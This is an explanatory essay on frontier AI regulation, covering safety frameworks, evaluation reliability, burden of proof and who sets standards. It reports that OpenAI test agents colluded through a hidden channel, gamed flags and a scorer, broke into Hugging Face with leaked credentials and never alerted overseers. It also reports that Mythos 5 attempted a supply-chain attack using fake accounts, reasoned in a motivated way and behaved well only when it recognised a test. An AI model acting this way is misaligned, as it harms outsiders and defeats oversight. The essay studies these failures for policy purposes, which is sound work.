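# From AI safety warnings to enforceable rules: tests, legal responsibility and the choice of regulator

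## What separates a safety warning from an enforceable rule

Frontier AI regulation is the body of laws, proposed laws and voluntary agreements on how companies build, test and release the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Laws often define these models by the computing power used to train them. A handful of companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. These companies know the most about what their models can do, and many of the warnings about the models come from them.

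A safety warning is a developer's statement, report or internal finding that its AI systems may cause serious harm. It does not require anyone to act. An enforceable rule is a limit on building, using or releasing an AI system that an outside body can impose, with penalties for anyone who breaches it.

Many warnings start from an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. An evaluation might measure how much a model helps someone trying to make a pathogen, or how often it can break into software with a known flaw. The large developers also write safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks usually contain thresholds, the measured levels at which a duty or restriction begins to apply. A safety framework looks much like a law on paper, but the company bound by it also wrote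 it, interprets the test results and can amend the text.

### What a rule needs

To work as a rule, a statement about danger needs five parts:

- A party with a duty. Someone identifiable has to do something or refrain from it.
- A measurable trigger. Two people looking at the same evidence should be able to agree on whether the duty has begun.
- Someone entitled to decide that the trigger has occurred, other than the party that would bear the cost.
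- A consequence for ignoring the decision.
- A right of appeal, because tests can be wrong and an order to withhold a model can cost its developer a great deal.

A speed limit has all five elements of an enforceable rule. The driver owes the duty, the number on the sign is the trigger, a police officer and then a court decide whether the driver broke the limit, the penalty is a fine, and the driver can contest the ticket.

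For AI, the trigger is especially hard to define. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of a proposed federal framework, objects that there are no agreed methods for measuring several of the main risks, including loss of control, recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) and even the ability to help with cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. The framework's duties on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability depend on the phrase "severe risk", which it leaves undefined. The paper cites as a precedent a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, which still has no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years after Congress passed it.

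### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, running commands and using software tools. OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the tests ran in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, and the company had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true ability. GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model took part, and the research model drove most of the intrusion.

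METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work on its premises for six days.

In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. By mistake, some tasks had no solution. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in the cache of Artifactory, a tool they used to install software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. Starting on the evening of July 8, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the cache.

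Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they expected the automated scorer to read the record of their actions and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. They therefore tried to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to find out from records of other ExploitGym runs held at Hugging Face. On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents got their own code running on the company's servers, and roughly 700 joined the attack. METR believes OpenAI had never implemented the check they were trying to get around.

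The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that hacking a real company was outside the assignment. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) quoted one agent that acknowledged this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

According to OpenAI's own count, summarized in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. In a later update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI called the intrusion the most severe activity of its kind it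 had identified from its models.

The weeks before the attack matter more to the question of warnings and rules than the attack itself. About a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, an internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Staff traced the alarm to agents using the board to move through the network, but the people on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Two employees had also warned top executives by email that nobody was adequately monitoring the newest models during testing, according to a New York Times summary reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

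OpenAI could detect warning signs and had staff who understood them, but it had not fixed a point at which a test must stop. Nobody outside the company could have stopped the test either. OpenAI conceded in its report that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

The investigation afterwards was voluntary as well. OpenAI set the dates it covered, agreed with METR on seven questions, and could redact non-public information from what METR published. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise or the planned repairs. METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis, a benefit it valued at roughly $400,000. It reported that OpenAI had been forthcoming and had not redacted anything important without saying so. But its investigators also disclosed that they had worried about discouraging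 AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgment calls in the drafting. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have had less reason to worry about that.

### Three statements from the autumn of 2026

The break-in prompted a series of public statements by developers. Three of these statements sound binding, and the five parts of a rule provide a way to check whether they are.

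Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in September. He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

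His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators.

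That commitment does identify who has a duty, but it has no trigger, since access is continuous and no test result changes anything. The evaluators can check and report, but the essay gives them no power to hold back a model, and it states no penalty for Anthropic if the company dismisses them. The slowdown that the warning was about depends on the second and third steps, which require other companies and governments to act. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would include testing, auditing and "speed limits" on self-improving AI. He still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, so the trigger for that promise is the company's own belief.

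Anthropic's statement of November 10 comes closer to a rule, because it involves a real threshold. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if Anthropic either observes that much speed-up or expects it. In an amended S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. It based the finding on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

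Acting on an expectation is cautious, since a company that waited for proof might act too late, but it makes the finding hard for anyone else to check or dispute. Anthropic wrote the threshold, judged the evidence and announced the result. Only the filing is plainly enforceable, because US securities law penalizes material falsehoods in an S-1 and Anthropic could be penalized for misinforming investors. Its duty under that law is only to describe the danger accurately, so its prospectus could warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, as *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported. Any limit on the models themselves has to come from Anthropic's own policy, or from the state and European laws that hold developers to their published plans.

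The third statement had a president's signature on it. On September 29 Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed what Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, identified as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Other reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out its four points, which apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models:

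1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
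4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The duties are sensible and the parties are named. The second and fourth points might have mattered in June, when an alarm at OpenAI reached only the staff on call. But the signatories set no level of danger at which a company must stop, and each company's board makes the final decision. The White House announced no penalty or enforcer. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the companies would be policing each other, while House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary. Companies also have no appeal process, because there is no outside decision for them to appeal.

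Opinions differ on whether this is a defect. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the commitment as in many ways a positive step toward a self-regulation standard, though one that leaves other questions unanswered. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who both signed the commitment, each called it a start. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

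### Why a company that believes its own warning may not slow down

Even a company convinced of the danger may not slow down without a rule, as a small model shows. Suppose that two companies share a market worth 10 units. If both slow down or both race, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Both companies believe the warnings, and expect each company that races to add 3 units of harm to both of them, through accidents, lawsuits or public backlash. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives market share minus expected harm.

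| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A: 5, B: 5 | A: −2, B: 6 |
| **A races** | A: 6, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −1 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (6 against 5) or races (−1 against −2). B faces the same choice, so both race and end at −1 each, when they could have had 5 each by slowing down. Both companies are honest about the risk. Each expects to lose 6 units if both race, which is more than its whole share of the market, but racing is still its best choice.

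Racing gains a company 4 units of market whatever its rival does and exposes it to 3 units of harm from its own racing, so each company does better by racing. A company would slow down alone only if it put the harm from its own racing above 4 units. An outside penalty of more than 1 unit for racing would make slowing down the better choice for both, which is the purpose of the consequence in a rule. The table leaves out harm to everyone else, which a company may not count at all.

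Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom", and that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But he also argues that there can be a race to the top. If the best recruits and some customers prefer the more careful company, a company gains less than 4 by racing, and rivals copy the careful company's practices to compete. He bases this on his experience of hiring. When recruits told the companies they had turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic, those companies almost always became more interested in it. This is believable for practices that require little sacrifice, but much less so for giving up months of progress, and he himself concludes that slowing down needs coordination. Some forms of that coordination are legally difficult without government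 support, so he asks for an antitrust waiver.

Companies sometimes slow down without an order. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some model work and delayed the release of its next model, Astra, but by then the harm was public and state attorneys general were already asking it to preserve documents. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a race for market share and investors' money is dangerous, but draws a different lesson. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

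The alarm of June 27 could have led to an order to stop only if someone had already settled which test shows that a system is dangerous enough to restrict, who is responsible if it does harm, and which body may restrict it.

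## What a test must show before a rule can depend on it

In June 2026, OpenAI's staff saw a warning sign and had to decide on the spot whether it was serious enough to stop a test. Lawmakers can settle such questions in advance by specifying a test result and its consequence. Getting from a fear to such a result takes several steps, and the table shows them for an invented rule about cyberattacks.

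| Step | In the invented rule | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Someone uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers | The law describes the harm too vaguely to test for |
| Measurable ability | Breaking into a network without human help | Attackers may be short of something else |
| Set of tasks | 100 simulated networks | Some tasks have bugs, or are easier than real networks |
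| Score | The model breaks into 55 of them | The model cheated, or the testers gave it too little time |
| Threshold | 50 | A second run might give 48 |
| Legal consequence | No release until the developer adds working safeguards | The restriction is too severe for the evidence |

Defining the harm in a statute and deciding who runs the tests are legal and political choices. The steps between them are mostly measurement problems.

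### Whether the score tracks the danger

A test is valid if its score tracks the risk people are worried about. Construct validity means that the tasks measure the intended ability, and ecological validity means that the results carry over from the laboratory to real conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) asks auditors to safeguard both.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, grades cyber tasks by the experience a person would typically need to do them. In 2023 the best models managed apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience. In 2025 they began to complete expert-level tasks, which typically need more than ten years. This grading is a sensible way to turn "could help with a cyberattack" into something testers can count. But an expert also knows which targets matter and how to avoid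 attention, and separate tasks may not test either skill, so AISI also runs simulated attacks that take many steps.

A score can be wrong even about the tasks it covers. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in July the institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had likewise learned to produce flags without breaking into anything, so counting only flags would have overrated their hacking ability. UK AISI also warns that a bug may lower a score by stopping an agent from solving a task it could otherwise solve. The institute increasingly reads transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, alongside the pass rates.

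Rules that depend on a model's conduct rather than its abilities would need different evidence. UK AISI considers finding out whether a model will misbehave a significantly harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do.

### Whether the testers drew out the model's full ability

Elicitation means getting a model to show everything it can do, through better prompts, more tools or more computing time. A genuine high score proves that the model has the ability, but a dangerous model may score low because the testers did not elicit its abilities well.

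Test results now depend heavily on how much computing time a model gets. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually cap how many an agent may use. Working with the security company Irregular, UK AISI found that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than typical evaluations allow. With the larger budgets, models solved cyber tasks that had never been solved in earlier attempts. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that raising the caps changes how fast the field appears to be advancing. The Decoder reported that success rates rose by up to 25 percent in tests across seven benchmarks, with newer models benefiting most.

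Dangerous abilities may become even harder to test for. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) argues that some models keep improving when given more computing per task than they used in training, which makes testing much harder. Testers might have to use more computing on each task than the developer did in training to find where an ability levels off. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) also reports that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

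A legal threshold of 50% on a test is meaningless unless the rule also states the computing budget. Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* proposes replacing single scores with curves that plot performance against computing used, and updating companies' preparedness frameworks to account for realistic heavy use. A law could set its threshold at the budget a serious attacker could afford. Someone would have to keep revising that number, because the same budget will buy more as computing gets cheaper.

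### Whether another laboratory would get the same result

An agent works through a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model its tools, tracks its work and determines when it stops. Laboratories often use different scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives two scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the same set of programming tasks, 45.9% with a standardized scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, the company's own scaffold. A law restricting every model that scored above 50% would cover Opus 4.5 if it were tested with Claude Code, but not with the standardized scaffold. The paper also cites swings of up to nearly 48 percentage points for a single model on another benchmark, whereas researchers often treat a gain of 2 to 4 points as a meaningful advance.

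A model can get a different score when the same test is repeated. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on the same 15 customer-service tasks, using four scaffolds with each model. Changing the scaffold changed the number of tasks a model solved by up to four. But when the researchers repeated one test with nothing changed, the model solved 13 tasks instead of 11. With so few tasks, chance could explain much of the difference between scaffolds.

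The choice of scaffold can also affect which models rank as the most capable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings from different scaffolds agreed, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The result was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, although the lower estimate is very uncertain and could be as high as 0.58. The paper recommends testing with several scaffolds to judge the model itself. If people will use a model with one particular scaffold, testers can treat the two as a single product.

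Grading seems to cause less trouble. *UniACE* (2026) compared three AI graders with human graders on 300 agent runs. All three agreed closely with the humans, scoring at least 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary programming, web and office tasks. Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to compare because laboratories keep many of the tasks private. Test conditions also change within a single laboratory. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident in July, then tightened limits on the agents' internet access before resuming. A cyber score from June may therefore not be fully comparable with one from November.

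A rule that sets a threshold therefore needs to state which scaffold or scaffolds the test uses, and a margin of error. If the limit is 50% and the margin is ten percentage points, a score of 55% should lead to another test before any ban.

### The model and the safeguards around it

Developers add safeguards to many models, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what a person could do after getting past them or stealing the model, while testing with them on comes closer to showing what an ordinary customer can do.

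Two of Anthropic's models show why a rule has to specify which of these it means. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* explains that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, without the classifiers built into Fable 5, a related model that is generally available. A dangerous test result with classifiers off could justify limiting who gets Mythos 5. Before restricting Fable 5, a regulator would also want to know how well its classifiers work.

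Safeguard tests go out of date as attackers find new methods. In February, UK AISI described an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks, inputs that reliably get past a model's safeguards, against even the best-defended systems. In October, it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of openly downloadable protein models worked well, but that further training by a user might undo the effect. For models that anyone can download and alter, a rule should probably rely on tests run with the safeguards off.

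### What the UK AISI learned from its own incident

In July 2026, UK AISI tested whether several models, acting as agents, could break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off some safety filters. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also set up the task incorrectly, leaving it with no apparent solution. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents acted against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total.

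In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software the target might install. It submitted the code to a real developer's project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer to accept it. The developer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated.

In October, UK AISI summarized its inquiry into the causes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The full technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes two main experiments, both in simulated environments where the models could not harm anyone.

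The first experiment started from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. An agent on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's summary, indicating that the developer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. They let the model continue from each version of the summary, and separately asked it about the attack.

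With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question's wording, and three models showed a clear gap between answer and conduct when the researchers asked only whether the developer was real. Regulators therefore cannot rely on questioning a model to predict what it will do.

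Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the developer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers keep. In 12%, it treated a date in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although the year was 2026. The researchers found 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks may have caused it, though they had no access to details of the training.

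The second experiment tested whether other models would do the same in 100 different simulated cybersecurity challenges, each repeated several times.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
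| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Neither zero result proves that a model is safe. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to recognize that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs, and might have attacked more often in a longer test.

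When a model mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested, it may be behaving well because it is safe, or only because it suspects that someone is checking. The test score would be the same either way, but it would predict the model's behavior after release only if the model is safe. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement in newer Anthropic models came from better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point. A model that never mentions the test may still have recognized it, since the only evidence is its written reasoning, which nobody can fully verify.

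Bad behavior in a simulation is open to doubt for a different reason: a model that believes it is in a simulation might attack because it thinks no real person is involved. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence, because models can be wrong about where they are. Mythos 5 was wrong about this in July, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

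Disguising the tests better would help, but it is difficult. In April, UK AISI described a sandboxed agent that identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

### Illustration: no failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose a model never recognizes a test and behaves the same in tests as in use. Testers run 3,000 independent trials and see no failures. How often might the model still fail?

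If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through all 3,000 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Statisticians conventionally look for the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

A model with a failure rate above about 0.1% would have less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. The testers can therefore rule out rates above about 0.1% at 95% confidence, but they can't rule out lower ones. A rate of 0.1% would produce about 10,000 failures in ten million uses, and the test can't distinguish that rate from zero.

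Dividing 3 by the number of trials is a quick way to get the same answer. The limit is about 0.6% for GPT-5.5, which made no attacks in 500 runs, and about 1% for Opus 5.5, which made none in 300. These limits may be too low, because AISI repeated the same 100 scenarios and a model may behave alike in each repeat. If the repeats added no new information, the limit would be about 3% for both models.

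No developer can prove that its model never fails, so a law has to set a tolerable failure rate, which determines how much testing is needed. Ruling out a rate above one in a million uses would take about three million independent trials without a failure. Where one failure could be catastrophic, testing alone will rarely be enough, and the developer would also need safeguards that limit the damage.

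### Illustration: how much a failed test proves

Now suppose that 5% of models are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged models, about a third, are dangerous. The test is fairly good, but safe models outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among safe models produces most of the flags. If only 1% of all models were dangerous, about 8% of flagged models would be. Nobody knows what percentage of frontier models are dangerous.

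These numbers matter for the burden of proof, which decides who loses when the evidence is unclear. If a regulator had to prove that a flagged model was more likely than not to be dangerous, a flag alone would not be enough, and without more evidence developers could release all 45 dangerous models the test flagged. If developers had to prove that flagged models were safe, those 45 would stay off the market, but so would 95 safe models until their developers proved them safe.

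The better choice depends on how the harm from releasing a dangerous model compares with the harm from holding back a safe one. Holding back every flagged model is worthwhile if the first harm is more than 95 ÷ 45, or about 2.1, times the second. Holding back every model that passes is worthwhile only if the first harm is more than 855 ÷ 5, or 171, times the second. This supports letting developers release a model that passes but requiring them to show that a flagged model is safe, since they know the model best and can most easily run more tests. For harms thousands of times worse than a delay, however, even a pass would not be enough, and the burden of proof should rest on the developer from the start.

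A second test helps separate the dangerous models from the safe ones among those flagged. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, it would flag about 40 of the 45 dangerous models and about 10 of the 95 safe ones. Around 81% of the models flagged twice would be dangerous, which would justify a long ban much better. But requiring both flags would miss about 10 of the original 50 dangerous models, instead of 5. The second test adds much less if it uses the same scaffold or if models recognize both tests, because it will then repeat many of the same mistakes.

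### Whether such tests can support a law

These weaknesses make a serious case against writing tests into law. Scores depend on scaffolds and budgets, a clean test record cannot rule out rare failures, and some risks have no agreed measure. A law that relied on such tests could hold back safe models. It could also give dangerous ones an official pass, and people might then take fewer precautions than they would with no test.

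The usual reply is that other industries regulate with imperfect checks. Brundage and colleagues point out that consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains all get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI systems do. They propose four levels of assurance to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The first level matches the best current practice in AI. The second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access to private information and relies less on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change.

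The comparison with food is limited because an AI model, unlike food, may behave differently when it is inspected. Volkswagen's diesel cars did too. In 2015, US regulators revealed that the company had fitted them with software that recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Governments kept their emissions limits, and the European Union added tests on the road. The equivalent for AI would be to monitor models in real use as well as in the laboratory, though this monitoring cannot reveal a rare catastrophe before it happens.

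A worrying score is good enough evidence to impose duties that are easy to reverse, such as a report, a repeat of the test by someone else or a few weeks' delay, because a mistaken flag would then do the developer little harm. A long ban needs repeated results from different scaffolds. Current tests are weakest as proof of safety, because a dangerous model can look safe if testers fail to draw out its full abilities or if it detects that it is being tested. A pass can justify a monitored release, but the developer should still have a duty to keep looking for failures.

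## Who writes the common standard and who carries out the tests

Before a rule can rely on a test, someone has to set the threshold and the test conditions. Someone must then run the test and decide what the result means for the developer. This work divides into four jobs, which different bodies can do:

1. choosing the acceptable level of risk
2. writing the test method
3. running the test
4. judging the result

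American rules on arsenic in drinking water separate writing the standard from testing against it. The Environmental Protection Agency chose a limit of 10 parts per billion after considering limits from 3 to 20. Scientists could estimate how many cancers each limit would prevent, but those estimates could not settle how much households should pay on their water bills to prevent them. The agency also approves the methods for measuring arsenic. Certified laboratories test the water, and in most states a state agency decides whether a supplier has violated the limit.

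A frontier AI developer usually does all four jobs itself under its own safety framework. The table compares it with the alternatives.

| Job | Developer | Standards organization | Government institute | Private assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the acceptable risk | Bears the cost of caution but little of the harm | Has experts but no public mandate | Can advise elected politicians | Has no public mandate |
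| Writing the method | Knows the model best, but could write an easy test | Wins broad agreement slowly | Can draw on secret information | Works quickly, but methods differ |
| Running the test | Has full access and the most computing power | Does not usually test | Has expert staff, but often needs the company's permission | Brings fresh methods, but gets access by contract |
| Judging the result | Judges itself | Does not usually judge | Has no commercial stake | Depends on the developer for access and perhaps for fees |

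Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a political choice, and legislators, or a regulator answerable to them, have the best claim to make it. Most of the people a serious failure would hurt are neither customers nor shareholders of the developer, and the members of a technical committee are not elected.

Developers are better placed to run tests because they can do so throughout training, and outsiders do not need to repeat every test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, outside assessors who repeat its members' tests commonly concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This keeps costs down, but the assessor has to choose which results to check, or the developer could steer it away from awkward ones. The Forum also thinks outside testing may be particularly helpful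 in classified areas, where a company may lack the necessary data. A government institute is an obvious choice for testing whether a model helps with nuclear weapons.

### How a technical standard gains legal force

A technical standard is a published description of how to make, do or measure something. Companies can ignore most standards unless a legislature, regulator or court gives the standards legal force.

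Legislators can make a standard compulsory by citing it in a statute, as the US Congress did in 2008 with a toy safety standard written by a private organization, ASTM International. When ASTM revises the standard, the new version takes effect after 180 days unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission objects. An AI law would need a similar way to update its standard, since any computing budget written into the law would soon be out of date. Without the commission's power to object, a private committee could change people's legal duties on its own.

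A regulator can also adopt a standard. The European Commission, for example, asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write what EU law calls a harmonised standard. Once the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product meeting it also meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to show that its method is good enough.

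Courts can give a standard force without legislation. After an accident, a judge or jury may treat a widely followed standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. This works only after someone has suffered harm, and a court may still find that a whole industry's usual practice was careless.

### The standards that exist so far

A law requiring tests for dangerous abilities in frontier models would have little to cite as a standard. The Frontier Model Forum says its own reports describe current practice, because prescribed standards do not yet exist. It warns that without them, assessors design their tests differently, which makes the results hard to compare.

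The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published a general AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. It covers how an organization manages its AI work, such as how it assigns responsibilities and reviews risks. It sets no limits on a model's capabilities, so a certified company could still release a dangerous model. An ISO standard typically takes about three years to write, and developers release several generations of frontier models in that time.

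The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the EU's AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. That October, a draft on quality management became the first to reach the formal comment stage. The standards are mainly for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, while a separate Code of Practice covers the most capable general-purpose models.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) handles AI testing and standards for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose guidance is voluntary unless a legislature or agency adopts it. In January 2026 the institute published draft guidance on running automated tests of language models and reporting the results.

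Assessors have begun to standardize their own working conditions. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce promises to document its terms using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

Any standard for testing dangerous abilities will have to leave out the test tasks, because developers could train models on published tasks, deliberately or by accident. The standard could still specify how testers choose and report the scaffold, the computing budget and the margin of error. A government institute could keep the tasks secret and replace them as models improve.

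### Governments as testers

CAISI also tests models. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the US institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

By 2026 government testing had drawn harsh criticism. The newsletter Transformer titled its April issue *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, publishing it as OpenAI released a new model. The issue also reported that CAISI was about to get a new director, Chris Fall.

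Voluntary reviews tend to lack depth and openness. A company that submits a model by choice can influence how long the testers have it and how much they see, and a few days may not be enough to find everything the model can do. The public also has no right to the results. CAISI has more freedom with models that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it did not need the company's cooperation to do so.

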